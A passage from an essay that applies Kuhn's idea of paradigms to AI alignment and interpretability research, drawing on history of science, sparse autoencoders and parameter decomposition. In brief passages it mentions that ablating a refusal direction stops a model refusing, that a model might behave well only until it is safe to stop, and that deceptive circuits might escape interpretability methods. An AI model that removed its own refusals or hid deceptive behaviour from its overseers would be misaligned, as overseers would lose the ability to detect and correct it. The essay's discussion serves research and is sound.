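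A 2024 discovery by Andy Arditi and colleagues may be a better candidate, although the people who cite it don't call it an exemplar. Arditi's team showed that a model's refusal of harmful requests depends on a single direction in its internal activity. Researchers can remove that direction to stop the model refusing, or add it to make the model refuse harmless requests. thezvi considers the team's paper the only earlier one that could plausibly be said to have anticipated emergent misalignment, though he doesn't think it predicted the result. Kuhn thinks exemplars work by helping scientists see a new problem as like a solved one, and the researchers who later looked for a misalignment direction treated their problem much as Arditi's team had treated refusal.

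But if this is an exemplar, it is one only for interpretability researchers. It may also have misled some of them, since Li and colleagues found that misalignment doesn't always have a single direction that carries over between models. Kuhn wouldn't count that finding against the exemplar, because he expects researchers to discover an exemplar's limits by extending it to new cases.

### Aiming at results that rivals would accept

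If the field lacks an achievement that its schools share, better definitions and longer explanations won't supply one. Researchers should spend more effort on results that people outside their own school would have to take seriously. Before running an experiment, they can start by asking a few of those people what they expect to happen and what outcome would change their plans. Betley's team did something similar with its survey, so people who later called the result obvious were not very convincing. A survey that also recorded each respondent's school would show which schools' expectations the result contradicted.

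Funders could likewise look at who uses a result. A method that only its inventors' colleagues adopt may still be excellent, but it isn't yet a model for the field. Sharing data and code makes rivals more likely to adopt a method, and so does testing competing explanations on the same AI models, as the new benchmark allows. This work is often less exciting than another demonstration, so funders may have to pay for it deliberately.

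Funders shouldn't support only work that every cluster already considers important, though. That rule would have excluded the attempt to bottle electricity, and probably the project that led to emergent misalignment. It would also favour problems that people can study in today's models, because those are the easiest to agree on. Researchers who think the decisive problems lie elsewhere will need time to develop their frames before they have anything to offer rivals. But it is still fair to ask them which result would impress someone who doesn't share their assumptions.

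## Fourth meaning: there is no unifying theory

Some people who call the field preparadigmatic mean that no theory connects its parts. Even a complete explanation of emergent misalignment would not change most alignment research. Physicists use the same mechanics for a falling apple and the orbit of the Moon, and chemists can use the periodic table to guess how an element they have never handled will react. Alignment researchers have no comparable way to use a theorem about agents to predict what a language model will do after training.

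Eleni Angelou, a PhD candidate in philosophy according to her CUNY Graduate Center page, has written several pieces that apply Kuhn's ideas to alignment. In a paper for a graduate philosophy of science seminar, she argues that researchers will have to reach normal science to solve the alignment problem. She points out that Boyle, Coulomb and Joule found their laws by applying a paradigm, not just by examining measurements. She expects alignment researchers to find their own laws once they broadly share a theoretical commitment.

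The seminar paper lists nine things a paradigm would do for AI safety. Six of them, such as training students and setting standards for solutions, need no unifying theory. The other three are quantitative laws, predictions and explanations, which come closer to needing one. But Kuhn doesn't think normal science needs many laws. He gives taxonomy as an example of a field that seems to manage with few, though he thinks a science generally becomes more powerful as it acquires more.

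### Alchemy, phlogiston and oxygen

In *Alignment's phlogiston*, Angelou starts from Wentworth's view that experts in the field share a "fundamental confusion". Adam Shimi had compared alignment to historical sciences such as archaeology. Angelou objects that archaeologists agree on how to study their subject, and she very much doubts that the average archaeologist feels fundamentally confused about it. She finds alignment more like alchemy. The alchemists agreed on goals such as eternal youth and turning one metal into another, but were deeply confused about their methods.

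This is a fair objection to Shimi, but it also suggests that a field can be mature without a unifying theory. Archaeologists have no equivalent of Newton's laws. If they are better off than alignment researchers, it is because they agree about how to do archaeology.

Angelou wants to know what turned alchemy into chemistry. If it was the discovery of something like phlogiston, she suggests, then researchers need to find alignment's phlogiston, which would bring them closer to alignment's oxygen. She offers this as a metaphor, and says she wouldn't trust anyone who reduced scientific revolutions to a simple series of discoveries.

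Many eighteenth-century chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance called phlogiston. They were wrong, but the idea gave a single explanation for processes that look very different. In this theory, wood loses phlogiston when it burns, a metal loses it when it rusts, and a smelter puts it back by heating ore with charcoal. Lavoisier later explained the same processes by oxygen, which wood and metal take up when they burn or rust, and which smelting removes from ore.

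Kuhn treats the end of alchemy and the discovery of oxygen as different kinds of change. He dates the first paradigm in chemistry to Boyle and Boerhaave, decades before anyone isolated oxygen, and says normal science in the study of gases prepared the way for the discovery. So the phlogiston chemists already had a paradigm, and oxygen belongs to the revolution that replaced it. One commenter on *Alignment's phlogiston* thinks chemistry became a science later, through discoveries such as oxidation and the conservation of mass. If Kuhn is right, alignment could stop being preparadigmatic by adopting a theory that later turns out to be false.

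The same history also gives a reason to want a good theory. Kuhn thinks several chemists of the early 1770s must have had oxygen-enriched air in a laboratory vessel without knowing it. He considers a discovery complete only when scientists have adjusted their theory so that they expect what first surprised them. Alignment researchers could likewise already have a decisive observation in their data but lack the ideas to recognise it.

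### Agency, learning or values

People who want a theory of alignment want different ones. Wentworth wants a theory of agency. In the AXRP podcast episode *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth* (2022), he discusses his plan to understand agency through natural abstractions, which are high-level concepts that very different minds would arrive at because of how the world is structured. His examples include financial markets and bacteria that find sugar, so he is after something much more general than a theory of AI. He doesn't consider natural abstraction a good paradigm yet, but according to *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, he thinks it is likely to produce one that is closer to right. The 2021 essay on paradigms warned that if a foundation of this kind proved inadequate, there might not be time to replace it.

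In a seminar paper, Angelou also includes agency as a concept that philosophers could help clarify, but expects the foundation of the new paradigm to be a theory of learning that explains how deep neural networks work. Angelou notes that Steven Pinker argued in the early 2000s that generic neural networks couldn't do things like embed one thought in another. Language models have since proved him wrong, but researchers don't agree on why they are so successful.

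*A case for AI alignment being difficult* places the gap in the theory of values. It argues that talk of alignment is incoherent without at least a preliminary definition of human values, and that if people don't really have values, they can't be seriously trying to align AI with them. This requires much less than a finished theory. The argument applies mainly to people who want AI to share human values, and has less force against someone who only wants to stop AI from taking over.

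*Alignment's phlogiston* doesn't say which theory is missing. The commenter who brought up conservation of mass speculates that alignment might need something like a "conservation of interpretability", but doesn't say what that law would state.

None of these theories would replace the others. For example, a complete account of how networks learn wouldn't establish what people value. Someone who says that alignment lacks a unifying theory should therefore say what the theory would unify.

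### One electric fluid or two

The electricians after Franklin shared a paradigm but disagreed about what electricity is. Franklin explained charge as an excess or shortage of a single fluid. In 1759, Robert Symmer proposed that there were two fluids. In his theory, an uncharged body contained equal amounts of both, so their effects cancelled out, and a charged body contained more of one than the other.

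Symmer's version dealt easily with the case that had troubled Franklin's, the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies, because each had an excess of the same fluid. A one-fluid theorist had to add an assumption, for example that matter short of fluid repels other matter short of fluid. With that addition, both versions fit the law that Coulomb later found, which in modern notation is

F = kq₁q₂/r²

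where F is the force between two charges q₁ and q₂, r is the distance between them and k is a constant. The charges repel each other if F is positive and attract each other if it is negative. A negative q can stand for missing fluid or for an excess of the second fluid, and the calculation comes out the same.

Kuhn uses this dispute to support his view that a universally recognised achievement unites a profession. Both camps kept building on Franklin's work and didn't go back to the competing schools of the 1730s.

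The precedent is only partly reassuring for alignment. The fluid dispute did little harm because both sides made the same predictions. But alignment researchers who disagree about whether training gives a model lasting goals of its own will expect different behaviour from it once nobody can supervise it.

### Chemists who did not believe in atoms

The chemists of the early nineteenth century disagreed about something more basic. John Dalton's atomic theory held that each element consists of atoms with a characteristic weight, which combine in small whole numbers. According to Kuhn, chemists got several of their fundamental tools from this theory:

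- **Constant proportion.** A compound always contains its elements in the same ratio by weight. Water contains 8 grams of oxygen for every gram of hydrogen.
- **Multiple proportion.** If two elements form more than one compound, the amounts of one that combine with a fixed amount of the other are in a simple ratio. Three grams of carbon combine with 4 grams of oxygen in carbon monoxide and with 8 grams in carbon dioxide.
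- **Combining weights.** Chemists can give each element a number and reuse it. If hydrogen is 1, carbon 3 and oxygen 8, then the ratio of hydrogen to oxygen in water is 1:8, that of carbon to oxygen in carbon dioxide is 3:8, and that of carbon to hydrogen in methane is 3:1.

Atoms explain all three rules, but a chemist with a good balance could use the rules without believing in atoms, and many did. Kuhn writes that chemists could base their work on these tools and still disagree, sometimes vehemently, about whether atoms exist, but he counts them as one community.

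Mendeleev's periodic table also came late, in 1869, when chemistry had been a mature science for generations. The lack of anything similar therefore can't make alignment preparadigmatic in Kuhn's sense. A common theory also doesn't guarantee a common paradigm. Kuhn points out that solid-state physicists and field theorists share the Schrödinger equation, the basic equation of quantum mechanics, but have only its more elementary applications in common.

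The disagreement did cause problems for chemists. Combining weights alone can't settle whether a water molecule contains one hydrogen atom or two. If it contains one, an oxygen atom weighs 8 times as much as a hydrogen atom, and if it contains two, 16 times as much. Chemists therefore used rival sets of atomic weights and wrote different formulas for the same substance until the 1860s. Mendeleev needed reliable weights to arrange his periodic table. The sceptics also used tools that came from someone who did believe in atoms.

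### Systems that nobody has built yet

Kuhn says that some communities need to agree on theory more than others, depending on what they do. Chemists could weigh the substances they wanted to understand, but alignment researchers want to predict how systems that nobody has built yet will behave, so they may need a theory more than chemists did. A technique they all share may work on today's models and fail on later ones, and without a theory they may not know when to expect the failure.

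Human supervision is the obvious example. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* argues that current techniques depend on it and that people won't be able to supervise superhuman models reliably. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (2020) raised a broader version of this worry. It examined research and media documents to see which kinds of AI system and which techniques safety researchers had covered, and found that their work concentrated on certain kinds of system and didn't anticipate future ones well enough. It recommends that researchers state which systems and techniques a given safety problem applies to.

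This is the best argument for the fourth meaning, but it overstates what a unifying theory provides. Classical mechanics unified far more than alignment researchers can hope to unify soon, and its predictions were still wrong for very fast and very small things. Dalton's rules, by contrast, generally worked for elements that chemists discovered later, whatever those chemists thought about atoms.

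How badly researchers need a theory also depends on how abruptly AI systems change. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is optimistic despite its warning, and calls alignment a machine learning problem that people can study scientifically as models advance. That could work if supervision fails gradually enough for researchers to measure and correct the failures. But if a model behaves well only until it is safe for the model to stop, the last experiment before the failure will look like a success. Researchers could foresee the failure only if they had some understanding of why the model behaved well.

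In *There is no royal road to alignment* (2022), Angelou considers the idea that alignment requires a "weird epistemology" because researchers must solve a problem before it appears. She suspects that people working on a problem overestimate how unusual it is, and that comparing alignment with episodes from the history of science would make it look less peculiar. She argues that theory comes first in most scientific practice, and that when it doesn't, people are doing engineering. On this view, building AGI as fast as possible is engineering, while making it safe is science.

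Kuhn partly agrees. He writes that facts collected with little guidance from theory have only very occasionally led to a first paradigm, as in ancient statics, though the guidance can be as crude as the belief that electricity is a fluid. He also says that technology has often played a vital role in the emergence of new sciences, because crafts supply facts that casual observation would have missed. Angelou therefore separates science from engineering too sharply, and AI companies may similarly be supplying alignment researchers with facts.

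### What survives a change of methods

Wentworth's *Look for principles which will carry over to the next paradigm* suggests how to work on theory without knowing what the final theory will be. His example is Emmy Noether's 1918 theorem that each symmetry of the laws of physics implies a conserved quantity. If the laws are the same everywhere, momentum is conserved, and if they are the same at all times, energy is conserved. Noether's proof covered only the kinds of system found in classical physics and didn't carry over to quantum mechanics, but the principle did, and arguably became simpler.

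Wentworth tries to find principles like this in his own work on abstraction. He uses probability and information theory, although he knows they can't cover mathematical abstractions such as addition, because probability theory assumes logic. They still let him prove results such as his Telephone Theorem, which holds that information sent over a long enough distance is either completely lost or conserved almost perfectly. He expects some version of the theorem to survive even if later researchers redefine "information" and "distance".

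Wentworth doesn't try to jump straight to the next framework, because knowing where the present one fails still leaves too many possible replacements, and principles narrow the search. He says Einstein "just" put an interpretation on mathematics that was basically there already. But Wentworth also thinks it would be a mistake to ignore the next framework. At the start-ups where he worked, most code lasted less than a year, while knowledge about users stayed useful. In early 2022 he expected the next paradigm in AI within five years. Language models are still central, but companies now also train them to reason at length and act as agents, so some change of the kind he expected has happened.

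Wentworth's example of work that didn't carry over is disputed. Chris Olah's team had studied neural networks that process images, and Wentworth thought they had to start almost from scratch when they turned to transformers, the design behind language models. A commenter replied that the team had made fast progress on transformers and that the idea of circuits had transferred fairly well. Researchers were still looking for circuits in language models years later, which supports the commenter. If the commenter is right, an idea can remain useful after AI methods change, even without a unifying theory. However, the move from image networks to transformers was a smaller step than a move to systems that can outwit their overseers.

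Wentworth mostly trusts his instincts about what will carry over, and names simplicity and generality as the main factors. These criteria are too weak. As he mentions, physicists before Einstein built Galilean relativity into their models and later had to abandon it. It was also simple and general, so someone applying his criteria in 1900 would probably have kept it. He also advises Olah to look, at a minimum, for principles or tools that are useful for both image and text models, which is easier to check.

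Another commenter doubted that alignment research could consist only of understanding the world, since it also aims to prevent a catastrophe and needs a plan for doing so. Wentworth compared planning for alignment to planning a holiday in Australia, where people book flights and a hotel in advance but don't plan easy parts like getting from the airport to the car rental centre. He argued that if the hard parts of alignment are all about understanding, research can in principle be only about understanding. People who think the hard part is getting companies to use what researchers already know will expect much less from a theory.

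### Theory and experiment at the same time

Someone who calls alignment preparadigmatic in this sense has a good reason to fund foundational work, including work on theories that most of the field doubts, since even chemists who rejected atoms benefited from Dalton's atomic theory. A funder could ask theorists which of their results would be useful to a researcher who thought the theory was wrong. Experimenters can also look for lasting principles by repeating a finding on a different kind of model before treating it as general.

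The lack of a theory is a poor reason to delay experiments. Angelou thinks theory comes first, but she says in *There is no royal road to alignment* that the most apt answer to how to speed up science is to do more empirical work, build more models and test them. She had hoped the philosophy of science could offer a shortcut and concluded that it couldn't. The theory may also never take the form people hope for. The alignment researcher Thomas Kwa expects theories of agents to look more like biology than physics. If he is right, researchers who put off experiments until they have an equivalent of Newton's laws might wait forever.

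## Fifth meaning: the field has a paradigm, but not a good one

Some people hope that mechanistic interpretability will lead to a "grand unifying theory" of deep learning, which developers could use to build safer models. In 2024 an interpretability researcher examined this hope in a LessWrong post and concluded that the field lacks good paradigms. The author took three tests from Kuhn. A paradigm should have good evidence behind it, apply to many cases that look different, and leave others something to build on. The author then scored the leading candidates out of 5:

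| Candidate | Evidence | Generality | Open-endedness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A mathematical description of how transformers compute | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Networks represent concepts as directions in their internal activity | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Networks represent more concepts than they have neurons | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The mathematical description scores best, but the author finds it too low-level, like describing all of an organism's chemistry when the question is whether the organism has goals. The other two seem too vague to support a theory.

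Only the open-endedness test closely matches one of Kuhn's conditions for a paradigm. He allows a paradigm to have weak evidence, and the tests leave out his other condition, that an achievement must win people over from rival approaches. The scores therefore help show whether these ideas are good, but not whether interpretability researchers already share a paradigm.

### An inherited paradigm

Sharkey (2025) argues in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, a post based on a talk at Google DeepMind, that mechanistic interpretability researchers share a paradigm and always have. He defines a paradigm as a distinct set of concepts or thought patterns, including theories, methods and standards for judging contributions. His wording is identical to a popular online encyclopedia's. The definition is close to Kuhn's wide sense of "paradigm" but doesn't mention exemplars.

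Sharkey thinks mechanistic interpretability took almost all of its paradigm from computational neuroscience, which studies the computations that brains perform, and from connectionism, which explains thinking by networks of simple connected units. He gives examples of three kinds:

- **Concepts.** Networks represent things. They can spread a representation over many neurons, add several representations together, and build abstract ones out of simpler ones.
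- **Methods.** In 1959 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel studied neurons in the visual system by finding out what made each one respond. Interpretability researchers similarly collect the inputs that most strongly activate an artificial neuron. They also switch off parts of a network, much as neuroscientists cool or burn parts of a brain.
- **Standards.** In both fields, it counts as a contribution to show that a neuron seems to represent something interesting. Neuroscientists reported a "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in the human brain, and interpretability researchers reported a "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network.

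One commenter with a background in neuroscience found some of these parallels superficial. Most of the concepts date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped so much that it is hard to say which field they belonged to. Scientists in almost every field also learn about a system by turning part of it up or down. The commenter agreed that computational neuroscience was the best candidate among existing fields other than machine learning, but thought this was a low bar.

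The objection makes the ideas' origin less clear, but Sharkey's argument depends mainly on their having some earlier source. He could have made a stronger case with Kuhn's narrow sense of "paradigm", the exemplar. Hubel and Wiesel's work looks like one, since researchers approach a new neuron roughly as Hubel and Wiesel approached theirs. A list of shared concepts is weaker evidence, because people can share concepts without agreeing on how to solve a problem.

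Kuhn allows a field to start with a paradigm, as biochemistry did. But biochemistry grew out of mature specialties, and Sharkey himself says that computational neuroscience hasn't made a huge amount of progress, because brains are hard to study. Since Kuhn later accepted that even early schools have paradigms, interpretability researchers could have inherited one and still be in the period he had called pre-paradigm.

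### Two waves and a crisis

Sharkey describes smaller paradigms, which he calls "waves", within this inherited one. Kuhn also allows for smaller paradigms, since he thought a revolution could take place in a community of fewer than twenty-five people and go unnoticed outside it.

Sharkey dates the first wave to about 2012–2021. Most of its well-known work was on networks that recognise images. Some machine learning researchers doubted that such networks contained any structure people could understand, so simply finding and documenting some was a legitimate contribution. But many neurons are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars, so researchers can't explain a network neuron by neuron.

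Neuroscientists had observed the same thing in brains, perhaps as early as 1998, and called it mixed selectivity. Sharkey blames the first wave's crisis on a failure to import this idea. That is awkward for his argument, because it means the field lacked an important part of the paradigm it had supposedly inherited.

One explanation of polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across many neurons. The patterns overlap, but this does little harm if few features are active at once. The 2024 post compares superposition to an airline selling more tickets than it has seats. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage et al., 2022) studied the idea in small networks, and Sharkey dates the second wave from that paper.

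Researchers soon tried to recover the features with *sparse dictionary learning*, an existing technique from neuroscience. It approximates the activity of a group of neurons as a sum of patterns:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

Here x lists the neurons' activities on one input, each d is a fixed pattern that stands for a feature, and each f is that feature's strength on that input. There are usually more patterns than neurons, but most of the f's are zero, so a person needs to look at only a few features to understand one input. Researchers usually find the patterns by training a small extra network called a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), also traces sparse autoencoders to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, which supports this part of Sharkey's history.

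By 2025 Sharkey saw many unsolved anomalies in the second wave. Nobody had a satisfactory definition of a feature. A small dictionary missed features, while a larger one split them into narrower features, so no size seemed to give the network's real units. Researchers had proposed fixes for some of these problems, but he thought the fixes were inconsistent with one another or did not address the other anomalies.

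A thought experiment in the 2024 post shows how a dictionary could mislead people. Suppose animals differ only in leg length and tail length, and only three kinds exist. A sparse autoencoder would probably find one feature for each kind. These features would look easy to interpret, but they would miss the two measurements that describe the animals.

Results on practical tasks were also mixed. Sharkey says the last straw was a 2025 paper in which Smith, Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported negative results and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. The team had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but later wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this was mostly false.

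### Parameters instead of activity

Sharkey suggested that part of a third wave might come from *parameter decomposition*, which his team was developing. The method splits a network's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, into components that add up to the original parameters. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, for example, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the network's answers to questions unrelated to the sky.

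This proposal replaces the second-wave assumption that features are the basic units of a network. Sharkey instead treats mechanisms as basic and defines a feature as whatever property of an input activates a mechanism. He also expected the method to avoid some anomalies. A dictionary can grow without limit and keep splitting features, but components that must add up to fixed parameters have less freedom to do so.

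The researcher Adam Shai doubted that the change was so fundamental. He copied a passage of Sharkey's argument, replaced "parameter" with "activation", and got a plausible-looking case that the existing approach was already a new paradigm. Sharkey replied that he hadn't called parameter decomposition a paradigm or even a wave. He agreed that it kept most second-wave ideas, since he had designed it to solve their anomalies. But he expected it to make people less confused about terms like "feature" and "circuit".

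### Which community is it?

Sharkey concedes that his conclusion depends on treating mechanistic interpretability as a branch of computational neuroscience and connectionism. If it is treated as a branch of machine learning instead, he says, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because its members have had to fight for recognition and are still establishing facts, concepts and practices that others in machine learning accept. He considers both views valid and the choice between them subjective.

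Under Kuhn's rule, a paradigm belongs to a community and not to a subject. This makes the choice less subjective, because one can find out who belongs to the community. Barez and colleagues describe early studies of the insides of neural networks as coming from separate communities in language processing and computer vision, which later converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Sharkey himself is surprised that so few neuroscientists have taken up the subject. This suggests that researchers mostly belonged to machine learning, though they took many of their ideas from neuroscience.

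A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* thought even Sharkey's picture of machine learning was too narrow because it left out researchers in explainable AI, who also try to explain what models do. The commenter said these researchers had already discussed many of the problems on Sharkey's list. A history that included them would have more competing schools, and it would be harder to argue that all the schools shared a paradigm.

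But the struggle for recognition is poor evidence that interpretability researchers lack a paradigm. A small group can agree on its foundations while its neighbours ignore it, and Kuhn would look first at whether the members agree. Sharkey's claim is therefore most convincing for the fairly small group who worked on sparse dictionary learning. It is harder to apply to alignment as a whole, and the alignment researcher Thomas Kwa thinks Kuhn's model fits interpretability better than it fits the wider field.

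### What to call a field with a bad paradigm

Sharkey wrote that being unhappy with a paradigm doesn't mean there isn't one. The commenter TsviBT asked in reply what word people should use instead of "pre-paradigmatic". TsviBT thinks people use the term to mean that there is no remotely satisfactory paradigm for starting on "the parts of the field-to-be that really matter".

The 2024 post's author suggested saying that the field lacks good paradigms. TsviBT wanted an adjective and proposed "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". It would apply to mechanistic interpretability, AGI alignment and other areas, which TsviBT thought had enough in common for people to agree on a name for them.

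The author asked what the new term added. TsviBT answered that a good paradigm could probably exist for such an area, that people probably want one, and that its absence should shape their current work. The first point adds something. Astrology also lacks a good paradigm, but few people would call it "pre-" anything, because they don't expect a good one to arrive. The last point is the most important for researchers, but TsviBT didn't say *how* the absence should shape their work.

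TsviBT's term also combines two complaints that call for different responses. Researchers may be studying the right thing with assumptions that keep failing, in which case they should repair or replace the paradigm. Or the paradigm may work well but only solve puzzles that don't matter for safety. Researchers can then leave it alone and start work on something else, where there may be no paradigm at all. "Field-to-be" suggests that TsviBT had at least partly this second situation in mind, which is closer to Kuhn's pre-paradigm period than Sharkey's reply to such people allows.

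Shai asked what an ordinary researcher should do differently depending on whether the field is preparadigmatic or has a "not-so-great" paradigm. Sharkey wasn't sure the question was "very action-relevant". In the past he might have told interpretability researchers to learn more neuroscience. He now thought this would have saved them only a little time, and that interpretability had largely overtaken neuroscience as a source of useful ideas.

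### How a crisis differs from having no shared paradigm

Sharkey gives up on the distinction too easily, because it affects what researchers should do. Kuhn writes that research during a crisis closely resembles research before a paradigm, except that in a crisis the disagreement is smaller and more clearly defined. Researchers in both situations argue about fundamentals, but those in a crisis share a starting point and can often say where it fails.

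Astronomy before Copernicus is one of Kuhn's examples. Astronomers agreed on Ptolemy's system, in which the planets move on combinations of circles around a central Earth, and they knew which predictions were slightly wrong. The electricians of the 1730s, by contrast, had no common list of anomalies, because a result that one school struggled to explain was often another school's starting point. The astronomers kept adjusting the circles, but the system became more complicated much faster than it became more accurate, and a correction in one place tended to cause an error in another. Sharkey makes a similar complaint about inconsistent fixes to sparse dictionaries.

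The remedies differ too. Researchers who share no paradigm need an achievement that makes some of them abandon their separate foundations. Researchers in a crisis need to find the assumption responsible for the failures and replace it with one that explains both the anomalies and most of the earlier successes. Kuhn adds that scientists don't give up a paradigm just because it has anomalies. They wait until they have a replacement, and he thinks that rejecting a paradigm without one amounts to giving up science.

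Kuhn describes three ways for a crisis to end. Scientists may manage to solve the problem within the old paradigm after all, or they may set it aside for a later generation with better tools. Or a new paradigm may appear, and people fight over whether to accept it. Only this last ending would bring about Sharkey's third wave.

### What happened to the third wave

Sharkey said in June 2025 that a third wave still needed more scalable and robust methods, experiments, and a new consensus. His team has since made progress on the methods. Later that month, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced a replacement for the team's original method, which it described as impractical because it needed a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) then extended the work from toy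 models to a small language model with 67 million parameters.

The 2026 version splits each of the model's weight matrices into very simple matrices. During training, an adversary searches for the most damaging way to remove components that the method treats as unnecessary for an input, and the decomposition has to preserve the model's output anyway. A reader of Sharkey's post worried that researchers might explain the easy components and be left with one large component they couldn't explain. The method partly addresses this by treating any leftover difference from the original weights as unnecessary on every input, so the decomposition is penalised if removing the leftover changes the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one component by hand and changed which emoticons the model predicted.

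In the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the team called the approach "more-or-less ready" for use at scale on models people care about. Two months later, Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) still described scaling it to large models as computationally intensive and risky. They proposed recovering only the components that handle chosen inputs. In one test, they extracted the part of a small model that processes CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages, using about 7% of the computation that the full decomposition needed.

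*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026), from an outside group at the University of Florida, has since applied parameter decomposition to a much larger model, Qwen-3-8B, which has about 8 billion parameters. Parameters can be split in many ways, and the paper narrows the choice by tying each component to the activation features that it reads or writes. The larger scale is a good sign for the method's usefulness, but the reliance on activation features fits Shai's suspicion that parameter decomposition extends the second wave more than it overturns it.

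A reader of the announcement raised a different doubt. The method seems to depend on each component mattering for only a small fraction of the text a model processes. If a model were pursuing a dangerous deception, the circuits involved might be active much of the time. The method could then work well on most of the network but poorly on the part people most want to understand.

There is no new consensus either. In late 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team said in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explains that the team now grounds its research in measurable tasks connected to safety goals. The team described this work as broader than mechanistic interpretability. It didn't rule out that complete reverse-engineering might be achievable with more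 time, so its decision looks more like Kuhn's second ending, setting a problem aside, than like conversion to a new paradigm.

Anthropic has added to its tools without abandoning the old ones. In May 2026, its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method for turning a model's internal activity into text, partly because the output of sparse autoencoders is itself hard to understand. A month later, its *Circuits Updates* (2026) still described sparse autoencoders as valuable and presented a new variant. Second-wave researchers evidently still have puzzles they think are worth solving.

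Sharkey was therefore right that discontent was growing, but the crisis has so far produced no successor. Some of the later criticism also extends beyond one technique. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) calls mechanistic interpretability largely qualitative and notes that its researchers don't share a formal definition of a mechanistic description. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find that the field has no general logic for drawing claims about mechanisms from experimental results. This criticism fits Sharkey's account, since Kuhn expects people in a crisis to turn to philosophy and argue about foundations. But it is equally consistent with researchers never having agreed on these standards.

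Barez and colleagues divide current work into six "orientations" with different goals and assumptions, and say that none is best for every purpose. The orientations look a little like Kuhn's early schools, except that researchers with different orientations can use the same methods, which the early electricians did much less. These researchers disagree most about the purpose of the work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique of DeepMind's change of direction, warns that if people judge interpretability by its measurable effects on models, work that only improves understanding won't survive. A commenter on the DeepMind post took nearly the opposite view, that solving such measurable problems is what proves a field has become paradigmatic.

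The crisis reading has held up fairly well for sparse dictionary learning, where researchers shared a technique and could list its failures. It is less convincing for interpretability in general, because researchers disagree about what the research is for, and that disagreement is neither small nor clearly defined.

### Saying which assumption fails

Someone who thinks a field has a bad paradigm has reason to support work that replaces particular assumptions, and should be able to name them. Sharkey does this well by naming the assumption that features are basic and questioning whether sparsity is the right thing to optimise for. People who disagree with him about either can still know what evidence would bear on it.

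To collect such evidence, Hu and colleagues suggest that researchers treat the unit of explanation, such as a neuron, feature or circuit, as a hypothesis and test it against the levels above and below. In one experiment on the prefrontal cortex, neuroscientists could still read information about a task from a population of neurons after excluding the neurons selective for it. Anyone who looked only at selective neurons would have missed that information. Interpretability researchers can run the same kind of check by removing a feature and testing whether the rest of the network still carries the information that feature was supposed to represent.

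They can also test whether an explanation still holds when the model changes. Hu and colleagues cite work in which circuits kept carrying out much the same algorithm during training, even as their components changed. The algorithm is probably a better unit of explanation than the components in that case. Barez and colleagues would presumably see such tests as useful to several of their orientations, since a developer who wants to monitor a model also needs an explanation that will still hold after the next update.

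A funder who accepts the crisis reading could ask applicants which shared assumption they reject, which failures they attribute to it, and what their alternative predicts that the old approach doesn't. Funding some work on the old approach would still make sense, because people need its results to judge any replacement. It is harder to decide how far from existing ideas to look. Shai thinks researchers lack the right framework for understanding intelligent systems, whether brains or networks. Sharkey also supports searching far from current ideas, but thinks a successor is at least as likely to be close to them, partly because researchers have to be persuaded to adopt it.

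The same questions apply to people who say that alignment as a whole has a failed paradigm. If they mean, for example, that researchers rely too much on human supervision, researchers can test that claim by looking for the point at which supervision starts to fail. But if they mean that existing work succeeds on problems that don't matter, as Wentworth believes of much of the field, correcting its assumptions may only improve the solutions to those problems. A funder who agrees with Wentworth should pay people to start on the neglected problems, even if they can't yet say what a good solution would look like.

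## What the word can and cannot show about research strategy

Some people draw practical conclusions from the word "preparadigmatic" alone, such as that nobody should be confident about how AI will turn out, or that researchers ought to establish a paradigm. These arguments are sound only if they use the word in one sense throughout, Kuhn's pattern holds beyond the few sciences he studied, and alignment is the kind of field the pattern covers.

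### Uncertainty about extinction

shminux (2023), in *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, starts from the view, generally accepted on LessWrong, that alignment is in Kuhn's first phase. Yet plenty of people there are quite sure that AI will kill everyone, or quite sure that it won't. shminux doesn't see how anyone can rationally be so confident about something that has neither empirical confirmation nor sound science behind it.

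Whether this follows depends on what the field is missing. If researchers only describe the problem differently, one of them could still have good evidence about the danger. shminux calls the word "pre-paradigmatic" essential to the argument and says the field is full of unknown unknowns, with giant surprises in both directions. This is closest to the fourth meaning, since shminux's complaint is that nobody has a theory good enough to predict what advanced AI will do.

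Even in that sense, the conclusion doesn't follow directly. One commenter imagined an airliner that has lost every control except the engine throttle. A pilot with no theory of how the throttle affects the plane's path can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end, but can predict that the plane will eventually stop and that only a few of the possible ways of stopping are good. A sceptic asked how anyone had found out that AI is like this airliner and not like a ship, which just bobs about harmlessly when nobody can steer it.

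The two sides can agree that nobody can predict the path. They disagree about whether most uncontrolled outcomes are bad, and they need an argument about AI to settle that.

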